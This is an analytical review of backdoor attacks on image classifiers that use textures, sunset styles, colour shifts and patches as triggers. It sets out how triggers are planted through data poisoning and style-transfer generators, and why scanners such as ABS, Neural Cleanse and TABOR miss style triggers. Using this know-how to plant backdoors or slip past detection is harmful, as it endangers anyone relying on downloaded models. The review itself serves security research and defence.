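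Hoak and colleagues checked their method against human judgement. Ten graduate students looked at ordinary ImageNet photographs and chose the best description of the texture from four options. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Agreement was above 90% for hairy and fluffy textures but only 13% for cobwebbed ones. So the method often picks up something that people can see, but the check did not include the misleading photographs, where the circularity matters most. The texture-only pictures are better evidence because the researchers knew their textures in advance.

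### Signals in the dataset itself

If a network learns to connect dots with bibs because of the photographs in ImageNet, we should be able to find such connections by studying the dataset alone. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels. With a thousand classes and many candidate patterns, some links will arise by chance, so they used statistical controls to discard those. The remaining patterns changed trained models' predictions in a predictable direction, and their effects were more targeted than those of generic image corruptions.

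Liu and colleagues had to adjust their patch against a particular network, and Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors through a similar search. Mandal and colleagues instead derive their patterns from the source data, without optimising them against the model under attack or a substitute for it. This probably helps explain why the patterns transfer across architectures. Networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same accidental connections, even if their designs differ.

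The study gives a reason to expect clean models to share weaknesses, but it does not provide a baseline for any particular texture patch. The signals it describes are statistical patterns linked to labels, and they need not be textures. A pattern can also change a model's output predictably without achieving a high attack success rate. For example, it might move "zebra" from fiftieth place to fifth without making it the model's answer.

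In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, the published version of their study of natural backdoors, Tao, Cheng and colleagues also attribute the problem mainly to dataset composition, and partly to architecture and training procedure. They found at least one natural backdoor in each of the 54 ordinary models they examined, and report that defences designed for planted backdoors work less well on natural ones.

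### Whether a planted trigger differs from a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. In one example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on these photographs were biased towards predicting "cat" whenever a picture contained a hat. In another, adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make a network trained on unaltered data classify it as "tennis ball".

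A training set with many cats in hats could come from an attacker or from owners who like dressing up their cats. The two sets could be identical and would then produce the same network. Any detection method that uses only the training set must give the same result for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. To do better, the method has to assume something about how attacks differ from ordinary data.

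Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume:

- The poisoned images stand apart from clean ones in the network's internal features.
- The trigger has a known form, such as a small patch.
- Poisoned images do not improve accuracy on clean ones.
- The clean data contain features so common and so informative that a classifier can manage without the rarer ones an attacker could imitate.

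An attacker who knows which assumption a defender relies on can try to break it. For example, using a hat as the trigger breaks the assumption that triggers are small or faint patterns.

The argument is weaker outside its own setting. Someone with an older copy of the dataset, or records of who supplied each image, could find the altered pictures without knowing anything about triggers. Many attacks also leave wrong labels that a careful person can spot, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit in BadNets. Textured triggers can leave less of this evidence, because a patch of zebra stripes labelled "zebra" is arguably labelled correctly.

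Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define strength through the expected output g(k) on images with a feature after training on exactly k images that have it:

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The output here is the margin by which the network favours an image's given label, which for a poisoned image is the attacker's label. In a successful attack, g is low when the network has trained on no poisoned images (k = 0) and high once it has trained on all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. To estimate the strength of features, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of CIFAR-10. They then removed the images most closely tied to the strongest features, usually a tenth of the set, and retrained. Accuracy on images with the trigger, which had ranged from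 11% to 76% across eight versions of the attack, rose to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

In one version, with 5% of the images poisoned, the estimate failed at first. Even a random half of the training set contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller random subsets fixed this. The measure can therefore miss a trigger that the network already responds to fully, and a texture that a clean network recognises could cause the same problem for a different reason.

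Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, looked for backdoors in the part of CLIP-type models that processes text, and found natural ones even in OpenAI's official CLIP. They distinguished these from planted backdoors by the shape of the loss around the recovered trigger, which is a smooth bowl for planted backdoors and an irregular surface for natural ones. The method was useful but not conclusive, since about one in eight of the CLIP models it flagged was clean. It also deals with triggers made of words, so it doesn't show that natural and planted image textures would differ in the same way.

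### How much of a striped patch's success is a backdoor

Hoak and McDaniel's result for stripes allows a rough calculation for the zebra patch. Suppose the patch fools a clean model 38.1% of the time and poisoning raises that to 95%. The clean-model figure is probably too high, since a small patch would likely fool the model less often than their pictures did.

The difference is 56.9 percentage points, so poisoning changed the answer to "zebra" for at least 56.9% of the images. The true share could be slightly higher, because a few images that fooled the clean network might not fool the poisoned one. It can't exceed 61.9%, the share that the clean network did not call zebras.

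On at least 33.1% of the images, both networks output "zebra". Poisoning gained the attacker nothing on these images, since the patch would have worked without it. The poisoned network may still be using what it learned from real zebras, the link that the attacker planted, or both. Comparing success rates cannot show which, but altering the stripes and testing both networks again might.

How much of the 95% counts as a backdoor also depends on the definition. If a backdoor must be planted by an attacker, only the 57% to 62% of images that poisoning changed can count. Tao and colleagues deliberately leave origin out of their definition. A model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on ordinary images and a single trigger sends most other images to the chosen class without changing how a person would classify them. By this definition, the poisoned network's whole 95% counts, but the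 clean network has no backdoor because the patch works on fewer than half of the images. If the patch had worked on 80% of images in the clean network, that network would have had a backdoor too, and the attacker would only have made it more reliable.

Tao and colleagues' definition suits someone deciding whether a model is safe to use, because a patch that works is dangerous wherever the weakness came from. The narrower definition is right for judging an attack method, because that requires knowing what the poisoning achieved.

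The striped patch is also a difficult case for the defence that Khaddaj and colleagues propose. They expect a model to respond only weakly to the trigger before poisoning, and say they would otherwise consider the model already compromised. With stripes, g starts higher and has less room to rise, so the trigger may not be the strongest feature in the training set. Real zebra photographs contain much the same feature, so the method might remove some of them along with, or instead of, the poisoned images. Its good results on arbitrary patches may therefore not carry over to patches with the texture of the target class.

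Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no clean version to compare it with. If natural weaknesses come mostly from the dataset, as Tao and colleagues and Mandal and colleagues suggest, another network trained on the same data can serve as an inexact substitute. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 differed by 4.5 points on the same striped pictures, and a patch that Liu and colleagues fitted to one network hardly worked on VGG-16. Testing several clean networks would give a range for the baseline, and a success rate well above it in the downloaded model would be good evidence of a planted backdoor.

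## A sunset style as the trigger

A trigger can also be a change to the look of the whole image, most simply a photo filter. Yingqi Liu and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, trained classifiers to output the target class for any picture processed with one of two Instagram filters. The Nashville filter makes a photo yellowish and raises its contrast. The Gotham filter turns it black and white, with high contrast and a bluish undertone. The filtered pictures set off the backdoor about 99% of the time, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

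The filters were test cases for ABS, a scanner that searches trained models for backdoors without knowing the trigger. It raises the activity of one neuron at a time and checks whether the output moves towards the same class for every picture. If it does, ABS searches for a trigger that activates that neuron. For filters, it searches simple formulas that compute each new pixel from the old one and the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels around it. The formulas it found caused the models to classify 90% to 100% of test pictures as the target class. Neural Cleanse, an earlier scanner that looks for small patches, detected only 17% to 33% of the filter backdoors.

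Liu and colleagues warned that ABS might fail if a more complex generative model produced the trigger, and three of them helped build such a trigger a year later.

### How a network learns to add a sunset

In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) used a style trigger that makes any photograph look as if it was taken at sunset. They produced it with CycleGAN, a method that learns from two collections of pictures how to convert one kind into the other. One collection held ordinary training pictures and the other held 250 photographs of sunsets. No scene appeared in both, so CycleGAN had no before-and-after pairs to learn from.

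CycleGAN trains four networks together. One generator, S, adds the sunset look, and another, R, removes it. Two further networks, the discriminators, try to tell generated pictures from real ones, which pushes S to produce convincing sunsets. With that pressure alone, S could ignore its input and output any sunset it liked. Training therefore also penalises changes that R cannot undo:

cycle loss = average of |R(S(a)) − a| + average of |S(R(b)) − b|

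Here a is an ordinary picture and b is a sunset photograph. If S replaced a frog with a beach at dusk, R could not recover the frog and the loss would be high. A further term penalises S for altering a picture that is already a sunset. These losses do not separate texture from colour, so S can use any mixture of the two that satisfies the discriminator.

S computes the change to the pixels from each picture's content, so the change differs from picture to picture. It might turn a pale sky orange and leave a dark car almost as it was. Cheng and colleagues define a feature space trojan as an attack where T(x) − x is not constant, with T the function that applies the trigger. Taken literally, this definition also covers an ordinary patch, because the change a patch makes depends on the pixels underneath. A more useful distinction is that the sunset style, unlike a patch, doesn't leave the same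 pixels in every picture, so a scanner has no fixed pattern to recover.

The attack assumes that the attacker has the model and the training data, controls training, and publishes the finished model. This attacker is more powerful than one who can only add altered pictures to someone else's dataset. The attacker keeps S secret and applies it to any picture meant to trigger the backdoor. The target class can be any class, even one unrelated to sunsets, so the attack does not depend on the network having already linked a texture to a class.

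### Results on nine classifiers

Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on small photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB), the faces of 20 people (VGG-Face) and ten classes from ImageNet. The last column of the table gives the share of sunset-styled pictures that the original, unpoisoned model still labelled correctly.

| Pictures | Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate | Clean model correct on sunset style |
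|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 91.4% | 91.6% | 97.8% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 92.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet32 | 91.8% | 92.2% | 98.5% | 58% |
| GTSRB | NiN | 96.3% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 58% |
| GTSRB | VGG | 97.3% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 88% |
| GTSRB | ResNet32 | 96.7% | 96.9% | 99.9% | 79% |
| VGG-Face | VGG | 83.1% | 80.7% | 85.2% | 81% |
| VGG-Face | ResNet50 | 81.9% | 79.4% | 92.0% | 74% |
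| ImageNet | ResNet101 | 91.2% | 90.4% | 99.0% | 65% |

The attack works, but it was weaker on faces, where it also lowered clean accuracy by about 2.5 points. The ImageNet result comes from an easier task than the usual 1,000-class one. The paper reports using 200 test pictures per classifier, so gaps of a point or two mean little, and a figure such as 99.9% would require more than 200 pictures.

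Cheng and colleagues offer the last column as evidence of stealth. They argue that the objects must still be recognisable, because a model that never saw the sunset style can still name most of them. On eight of the nine classifiers, the sunset style did better by this measure than an Instagram filter or a trigger that imitates a reflection in glass. On ImageNet it did slightly worse, with 65% against 68% and 67%. But the measure doesn't test whether a person would notice the tint. The style also reduced the CIFAR-10 models' accuracy from more than 91% on ordinary pictures to between 55% and 61% on restyled ones.

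The paper does not report the clean-model baseline, which is how often a clean model gives the attacker's answer, but the same column puts an upper limit on it. Excluding pictures that already belong to the target class, a clean model can have given that answer only where it was wrong, which is 12% to 45% of the time. Poisoning therefore added at least 53 to 87 percentage points, depending on the classifier. The true gain is probably larger, because it would be this small only if almost all of the clean models' mistakes fell on the target class.

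However, a baseline of zero would be too optimistic. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that Instagram filters also change some of a clean model's answers. Tao and colleagues put filters and the sunset style in one category. They searched for natural backdoors of this type and found one with 60% success in a ResNet-50 that had undergone only adversarial training. They fitted that transformation to the model, so a style chosen in advance would probably succeed much less often.

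### The network had learned purple

Cheng and colleagues found that, after ordinary poisoning, a network had learned to respond to a purplish colour cast, one of many features the sunset-styled pictures shared. An overall tint is about as simple as a shared feature can be, so it is easy to learn. A plain colour filter that made ordinary pictures purplish, without the rest of the sunset style, also set off the backdoor.

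This made the backdoor easy to find, because a simple formula can describe a purple tint, and ABS searches for such formulas. At this stage, ABS flagged five of the nine models, all three for CIFAR-10 and two of the three for traffic signs. The other four may have learned something more complicated, or ABS may have missed a simple cue in them.

The success rates in the table come from the same stage. For some of these models, a rate of 98% may mostly measure how well the network recognises purple rather than a sunset style.

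Cheng and colleagues then retrained the models not to rely on such simple cues. After that, three scanners available in 2020, ABS, Neural Cleanse and Universal Litmus Patterns, flagged none of the models they were run on. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, later built a scanner that searches for the backdoor in a network's internal features instead of in the pixels. It caught 18 of 20 models with a filter backdoor and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean ones. They discuss the sunset attack as a motivation but did not test their scanner on it.

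Some evidence suggests that the retrained networks no longer relied on a simple tint. When Cheng and colleagues adversarially trained the traffic-sign models on clean pictures, the success rate of a simple filter trigger fell from 99% to between 42% and 44%, while that of the sunset trigger stayed at 97% or above. The two backdoors evidently depended on different features. But the paper does not identify the features that replaced purple, and they may not be textures. A rule such as "orange in the bright areas and violet in the shadows" would also be more complex than a tint but would still depend on colour.

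The purple result shows that the tint was enough to activate the backdoor, but not that the network needed it. Testing that would require removing the purple from the sunset-styled pictures and checking whether the backdoor stopped working. According to *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), patterns that the attacker never used can also activate a planted backdoor, because a network compresses its input so heavily that quite different changes to a picture can push its internal features in the same direction. The purple filter could be such an alternative trigger. Even so, the success of the sunset style does not prove that the network recognises sunsets.

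### Colour as a deliberate trigger

Three years later, colour became the whole trigger. In 2023, Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Color Backdoor*, added the same shift to every pixel:

p′ = p + t

Here p holds a pixel's three colour values and t is a fixed set of three numbers. For their main results, Jiang and colleagues use a colour system called LUV, in which one value is lightness and the other two describe the hue and its strength. The shift leaves every outline and surface pattern in place. They chose colour because people identify objects by shape, so a recoloured car still looks like an ordinary car.

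The attacker here controls only the data. With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, the results were:

| Pictures | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 89.8% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.9% | 65.9% | 96.3% |
| GTSRB | 93.3% | 93.4% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | 71.7% | 69.1% | 98.2% |

These success rates are close to those of the sunset style, although the datasets and networks differ too much for an exact comparison. Jiang and colleagues searched for a shift that a network learns easily and that still looks natural, but shifts picked at random also worked on 84% to 92% of pictures. So a network can learn a trigger with no texture, and the choice of colour matters only moderately. *Color Matters* (2026) studies the effect of colour in federated learning, where many participants train one shared model. It keeps the meaning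 of the trigger and the poisoning procedure fixed, varies the colour, and reports that colour affects the attack's success.

A network may not always rely on colour, even when a trigger includes it. Jiang and colleagues also compressed CIFAR-10 pictures as JPEG files, which mainly discards fine detail. Their colour trigger still succeeded 96.9% of the time, but the success rate of a filter trigger of the kind used to test ABS fell from 99.1% to 23.2%. If the network with the filter backdoor had learned only an overall tint, compression should have done little harm. It had probably learned something finer, perhaps a change in local contrast. Jiang and colleagues instead attribute the difference to having selected their colour shift for effectiveness, while the filter was fixed in advance.

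### What a claim about texture has to show

The sunset attack is weak evidence that texture makes a good trigger. The style may not contain much texture, and Tao and colleagues describe its effect simply as a brighter colour tone, like sunlight. In at least one network, the style's colour cast alone was enough to trigger the backdoor.

To test whether a whole-image style triggers the backdoor through colour or texture, researchers could make two hybrids of each test picture. The first would combine the restyled picture's lightness, which carries the style's shading and fine detail, with the original's colours. The second would combine the restyled picture's colours with the original's lightness. If only the second triggered the backdoor, the network would have learned colour. If only the first did, texture would be a serious candidate, provided the researchers had also matched the hybrid's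 average lightness to the original's, since a uniform change in brightness can be a trigger too.

The purple cast also weakens the argument that textured triggers should work well because networks are biased towards texture. Burgert and colleagues found that colour alone was almost useless to clean networks for recognising objects, yet the poisoned network here learned to use it. Colour is a poor guide to an ordinary class because the objects in it vary in colour, but every poisoned picture can share one tint. A cue's usefulness in ordinary recognition is therefore a poor guide to what a network will learn from a trigger.

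## Fur, skin, sweets and wood grain as triggers in a test of interpretability tools

The sunset style may owe more to colour than to texture. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used styles whose textures a person can name: jaguar fur, elephant skin, jellybeans and wood grain. They planted these backdoors to evaluate interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a network has learned, rather than to propose an attack. Because they knew the triggers, they could test a tool by checking whether a person looking at its output could pick out the right one.

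### Planting the triggers

Casper and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for two passes over the training set, with poisoned images mixed in. They described twelve backdoors, four of each of three types:

- For patch triggers, they pasted a small picture, such as a smiley emoji or a clownfish, onto one image in 3,000. It covered about 8% of the image. They varied its colours and position and blurred its edges, so that the network could not simply learn to look for a sharp border.
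- For style triggers, they used style transfer to redraw one image in 3,000 in the style of a chosen picture.
- For natural-feature triggers, they left the pixels alone. An object detector found training images that already contained a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut, and the researchers changed the labels of about one image in 1,500.

The researchers drew the target classes at random from ImageNet's 1,000. They designed half of the patch and style triggers to work on any image and the other half to work only on images of one source class. For the second half, they also added the trigger to images of other classes without changing their labels, which should teach the network to respond only when the trigger appears with the source class.

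Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, a report on a contest that used the same network, give these results for the styles:

| Style | Works on | Target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar | Any image | Vizsla (a hunting dog) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
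| Wood grain | Ladles | Capuchin (a monkey) | 82.0% |

The patches succeeded on 92.0% to 98.0% of images and the natural features on only 30.8% to 42.8%. Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The 2023 paper reports success rates of 40% or more for three of the four natural features, but in the exact figures in the later table, only the donut reaches 40%.

The lower rate for wood grain may not mean much. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, and the success rates of all four triggers tied to a source class are multiples of 2%, so each rate was probably measured on 50 images. If so, wood grain worked on 41 of the 50 ladle images and jellybeans on 48 of the 50 piggy bank images.

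In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Stephen Casper, the first author, attributed the weak natural-feature results to an imperfect object detector and to the variety of real objects, such as forks, which come in many shapes and lie at many angles. He said that style transfer was not very consistent either, sometimes wiping out the object in the picture and sometimes hardly changing the picture. The elephant-skin trigger still worked on essentially every test image, so even weak restyling may have been enough to activate the backdoor.

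### A texture that belongs to another class

Elephant skin is unrelated to ice cream. If anything, a clean network connects it with the Indian elephant, as Geirhos and colleagues found. Jaguar is also an ImageNet class, but Casper and colleagues taught the network to output a different class for jaguar fur. Poisoning apparently overrode whatever the network had already learned about these textures, using a little over 400 restyled images per style if the poisoning rate of one in 3,000 applies to the whole training set of about 1.28 million.

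The researchers do not give a clean-model baseline. But because the target class was picked at random, an unpoisoned network would probably label few jaguar-patterned pictures as vizslas, so nearly all of the 98.1% should come from the backdoor. With the zebra patch, by contrast, a good part of the success may occur even in a clean network.

Within a single task, a texture trigger does not need to resemble its target class for an attacker to get a high success rate. Matching the two might still help in harder conditions, but these success rates are so close to 100% that a benefit would hardly show. To find one, researchers could plant the jaguar style twice, once with "jaguar" as the target and once with "vizsla", and lower the poisoning rate until one of the two backdoors failed. They would also need to subtract the clean-model baseline for each target, because the jaguar target would start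 with an advantage. The benchmark uses only ImageNet classification, so it cannot show whether a match would help a backdoor survive a change of task.

The results also don't show that texture makes a better trigger than anything else. A smiley emoji patch did about as well as jaguar fur. The comparison is loose, since a style alters the whole image and a patch alters less than a tenth of it. But if texture bias gave the styles an advantage, it was too small to see here. Style transfer copies colours as well as texture, and the researchers did not test the two separately, so the network may have learned the jellybeans' bright mixture of colours rather than their surface pattern.

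A high score on a trigger tied to a source class does not establish that the network learned the combination of object and style. A network that called every jellybean-styled picture a ruler would also score highly on piggy banks, where the figure was 96.0%. Ruling this out would require counting how often the network labels other jellybean-styled objects "ruler".

### Whether people could recognise the triggers

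Many interpretability tools highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. Casper and colleagues tested 16 of these on images with patch triggers, and 15 failed to consistently beat a simple edge detector at locating the patch. The same test cannot be used for style triggers, because a style has no location to mark. These tools also require an image that already contains the trigger, which someone checking a downloaded model would not usually have.

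The main experiment therefore used feature synthesis, which builds an image or patch from scratch to make the network produce a chosen output. The researchers compared nine methods:

| Method | What it produces |
|---|---|
| TABOR | A pattern and a mask that says where to apply it, normally kept small |
| Feature visualisation (four versions) | A whole image that strongly activates the target class's output or an internal neuron linked to it |
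| Adversarial patch | A patch whose pixels the method adjusts directly |
| Robust feature-level adversaries (two versions) | A patch from an image generator, which tends to look more like a real object |
| SNAFUE | Natural pictures whose internal features resemble those of successful synthetic patches |

The researchers recruited 1,000 English-speaking adults who do paid online tasks and divided them into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of one method, and the tenth saw the output of all nine. For each trigger, a method produced 100 pictures and the participants saw its best ten. They then chose what the pictures most resembled from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The researchers made the wrong options moderately hard to rule out by choosing things similar to the trigger in colour or meaning.

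*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* reports that the group that saw all nine methods did best, averaging 49% over the twelve triggers. Casper and colleagues conclude that no method helped people recover the style triggers.

They reached that conclusion even though a few of the scores on styles looked fairly good. TABOR's pictures were essentially noise, but the researchers suspect that the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the wrong ones. Participants had to choose an option, so they may have agreed on one even when they recognised nothing. A score above 12.5% is therefore only weak evidence that a tool has recovered anything.

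The participants did not know how the methods worked, and Casper told AXRP that experts would probably do better. He gave the example of a picture made in the search for the fork trigger, which had something like spaghetti in the middle and stripes like a fork's tines behind it. Participants chose "bowl", but Casper thought someone used to such pictures might have noticed the stripes.

### Why a search misses a style

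TABOR and the adversarial patch method both search for one fixed pattern that makes the network output the target class when pasted onto many images. TABOR also adjusts the mask and penalizes its size to encourage small patches. This approach suits an emoji trigger, which looks nearly the same wherever it appears, but a style trigger, such as the sunset, changes each image differently. Jaguar spots might follow the line of a cat's back in one photograph and the spout of a teapot in another, so no single pattern would match both.

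For the style triggers, Casper and colleagues gave TABOR a mask covering the whole image and relaxed its penalties. That removed the limit on size, but TABOR still had to apply the same pattern to every picture. Such a pattern can imitate an overall tint but cannot give each object a new texture.

The limit to small patches only partly explains why the methods did not recover the styles. Feature visualisation produces whole images and could in principle fill one with fur, but one of its versions still did not recover the styles, despite being among the best methods on average. Even a small patch can contain a sample of fur. Perhaps the network responds only when the texture covers much of the picture. The researchers could check this by pasting increasingly large squares of real jaguar fur onto ordinary images.

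Another possibility is that the searches found patterns that were easier to find than the original trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* points out that patterns the attacker never used can also activate a backdoor, and a search that measures only the network's output does not favor the original trigger.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes a case of this kind. Its researchers searched for small patches that would fool poisoned traffic-sign classifiers. Most of the patches that reproduced a planted backdoor's effect also resembled its trigger. In one model, however, the trigger was an Instagram filter applied to the background, and the search found a patch on the sign that had the same effect. Someone looking at that patch would not have learned that the trigger was a filter.

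### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues then held a competition to beat the 49%, with a $4,000 prize. It was part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and closed in March 2024. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries in the main contest. Jieun Yun and colleagues came first and set a new record. They trained an image generator to produce patches that fool the network, penalised patches that looked like the target class, and compared the poisoned network's predictions with those of an unpoisoned one.

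The runner-up was FEUD, by Hayden Moore and colleagues. It searches for a patch, uses CLIP to describe the patch in words, and then gives both the patch and the description to a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce a more realistic picture. The *TrojAI Final Report* gives the share of participants who recognised each trigger from FEUD's pictures:

| Patches | | Styles | | Natural features | |
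|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | 92% | Jellybeans | 27% | Sandwich | 88% |
| Smiley emoji | 82% | Jaguar | 13% | Fork | 85% |
| Green star | 45% | Elephant skin | 5% | Donut | 76% |
| Strawberry | 17% | Wood grain | 5% | Apple | 3% |
| Average | 59% | Average | 12.5% | Average | 63% |

The participants were not guessing at random, although their average for styles is exactly what guessing would give. With 100 people, chance alone would rarely produce a score as low as 5% or as high as 27%. For elephant skin and wood grain, the pictures probably resembled one of the wrong options. The 27% for jellybeans could be a partial success or the kind of accident the researchers suspected with TABOR.

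FEUD seems to have gone wrong by finding ordinary features of the target class, or something close to it, even though it penalises resemblance to that class. For the jaguar style, where the target was a dog, it described a dog standing in grass with a toy. For elephant skin, where the target was ice cream, it described a plate of food with a banana. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, who came fourth, had a similar problem. When they searched for whatever most increased the target class's output, its natural features tended to obscure the planted ones.

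Comparing the poisoned network with a clean one is a way around this, because both should respond to pictures of dogs but only the poisoned one should connect jaguar fur with vizslas. Yun and colleagues used such a comparison, as did Angus Nicolson, whose entry lists the words to which the poisoned network is unusually sensitive. Only these two entries identified all four of the additional triggers that the organisers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. None of the four was a style, so this part of the contest did not test how well the comparison works on textures.

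In their report on the competition, Casper and colleagues write that these tools can now help people discover patch and natural-feature triggers, but "style trojans remain elusive". They offer two explanations, which could both be true. Current tools may be unable to represent a style, or the styles may be too hard for untrained participants to recognise. Showing participants correctly restyled pictures instead of a tool's output would help to separate the two explanations. If most people could then identify the jaguar fur, the problem would be with the tools.

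Newer search methods address parts of the problem. *InverTune* (2025) searches for triggers in CLIP models and reports that it can reconstruct even changes that affect the whole image. But it still describes a trigger by a mask and a pattern, so it faces the same difficulty as TABOR with a texture that follows each object's outline. *DISTIL* (2025) searches the internal representation of a diffusion model instead of pixels, and steers generation towards the target class and away from a source class. FEUD used its diffusion model only after the search had produced a patch, when the texture may already have been lost. Using one during the search could make a coherent texture easier to find, but a search that rewards evidence for "vizsla" can still produce a picture of a dog rather than the trigger.

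## How a trigger is given the texture of its target class

In the Pre-trained Trojan attack, Liu and colleagues matched the trigger's texture to its target class, so a patch meant to produce the answer "banana" has the texture of bananas. Other attacks pair unrelated things, such as elephant skin with ice cream, or a sunset with frogs or traffic signs. Liu and colleagues wanted a backdoor planted in a classifier to keep working after someone reuses its backbone to detect or outline objects. They did not need matching textures to fool the classifier itself, since much simpler triggers already do that almost every time. Their 2023 preprint tests each part of the design separately, so it provides the most direct evidence on whether texture makes the attack effective. The journal version appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in June 2025.

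### What the attacker controls

In the main version of the attack, the attacker only adds images to the dataset on which someone else pre-trains a classifier. They do not know the network's design and do not control training. A user later adds a component g to the pre-trained backbone f and trains g on clean images. The finished model computes g(f(x)), and the attacker influences only f.

The attacker wants an object detector to draw a box labelled "banana" around the trigger wherever it appears. An instance segmentation model, which also marks the pixels belonging to each object, should mark the trigger's pixels as banana too. The other objects can keep their correct labels.

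Liu and colleagues define the attacker's problem as choosing the poisoned training set that minimises the model's loss, after pre-training, with respect to the attacker's chosen answer. Solving this directly would require knowing g, so the trigger instead comes from an argument about which features should carry over from one task to another. That argument needs to be checked against the results.

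Another version of the attack targets models too large to train from scratch. The attacker downloads a clean model, fine-tunes it on a small number of poisoned images and publishes it on a page that resembles the original. This attacker does control training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users who download from the official site and verify the weights would be safe.

The data-only version of the attack would be hard to carry out against ImageNet. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), several paid workers voted on whether each candidate image contained the object in question, and a manual check of 1,500 test images found five errors. An attacker would have to get such workers to accept more than a thousand patterned cartoons as images of bananas. A collection without these checks would be an easier target, and a dishonest model provider could avoid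 the problem entirely.

### Two obstacles between classifying and detecting

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary backdoors should fail when the task changes, partly because the trigger may be tied to the original task. A backbone trained to classify may respond to the trigger through features that matter for classification, and a component trained for another task may not use those features. They argue that a trigger based on low-level features such as texture should be more reliable because many tasks share those features.

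They call such features "task-irrelevant", by which they seem to mean useful whatever the task. Taken literally, the term would conflict with the same passage, which lists colour and texture among the things that object detection relies on. The two works they cite for differences between tasks date from 1996 and 2013, before the detectors in their experiments existed. The claim that textures carry over better than other patterns is therefore closer to a hypothesis than an established fact.

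The other obstacle is the background, because an ordinary poisoned image shows the trigger on top of a photograph and a classifier labels the whole image. Liu and colleagues think the network therefore links the target class to the combination of trigger and background, and only weakly to the trigger itself. A detector labels individual regions of an image, so a link that depends on the whole image would be of little use.

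This explanation is not entirely convincing. Ordinary poisoning puts the trigger on photographs of many different things, so the background doesn't predict the label and the trigger is the only thing the images share. Several of the older attacks that Liu and colleagues tested also succeed on more than 99% of new photographs in classification, which would be odd if their backdoors depended on particular backgrounds. The background could still affect which features the network uses for the trigger and where in the picture they appear.

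### From a cartoon to a banana-textured patch

The trigger starts as an ordinary picture, called the content image. Liu and colleagues tried Hello Kitty, Pikachu, Doraemon and a flower. They randomly picked 40 photographs of the target class as style references, then trained a generator, a network that redraws the content image with the textures and colours of the references. The generator uses the design that Johnson and colleagues introduced for style transfer.

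Two losses steer the generator. The style loss compares Gram matrices, which record how strongly a network's feature channels occur together:

style loss = average over the K references of ‖G(T) − G(reference)‖²

Here T is the trigger, G is a Gram matrix, and ‖·‖² sums the squared differences between corresponding entries. Liu and colleagues compute this sum at several layers and add the results, so that the total reflects both fine and coarse patterns.

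Averaging over references has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose that one entry of the Gram matrix is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in three reference photographs. A trigger with 0.5 in that entry has an average squared difference of 0.06, and a trigger with 0.2 has 0.15. The best value is always the mean, because the loss can be rewritten as

style loss = ‖G(T) − mean G‖² + a constant

The constant is the spread of the references around their mean, which the trigger cannot change. The generator therefore only has to match the average texture of the 40 photographs, which may not be the texture of any one of them. Zebra coats are much alike, so their average probably still describes stripes. Umbrellas, another class that Liu and colleagues used, come in many patterns, and it is hard to say what their average texture would look like.

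The Gram matrix also sums over every position in a photograph, so unless the references are close crops, the average texture of "zebra" includes some grass. This may not hurt the attack, since a classifier trained on similar photographs could have learned to associate grass with zebras, but it makes "the texture of the target class" an imprecise description.

With the style loss alone, the cartoon would dissolve into pattern. The content loss prevents this by comparing the trigger with the content image position by position:

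content loss = (1/CHW) × ‖F(T) − F(content image)‖²

F is the feature map of one of the network's higher layers, with C channels, height H and width W. Higher layers respond to larger structures, so the trigger can change its surface and keep its outline. The total is

total loss = content loss + α × style loss

where α sets the weight of style. Its values in the experiments run from ten thousand to a million, which does not mean that style counts for a million times as much as content. The entries of a Gram matrix are small after division by the layer's size, and squaring the differences between them makes the style loss smaller still.

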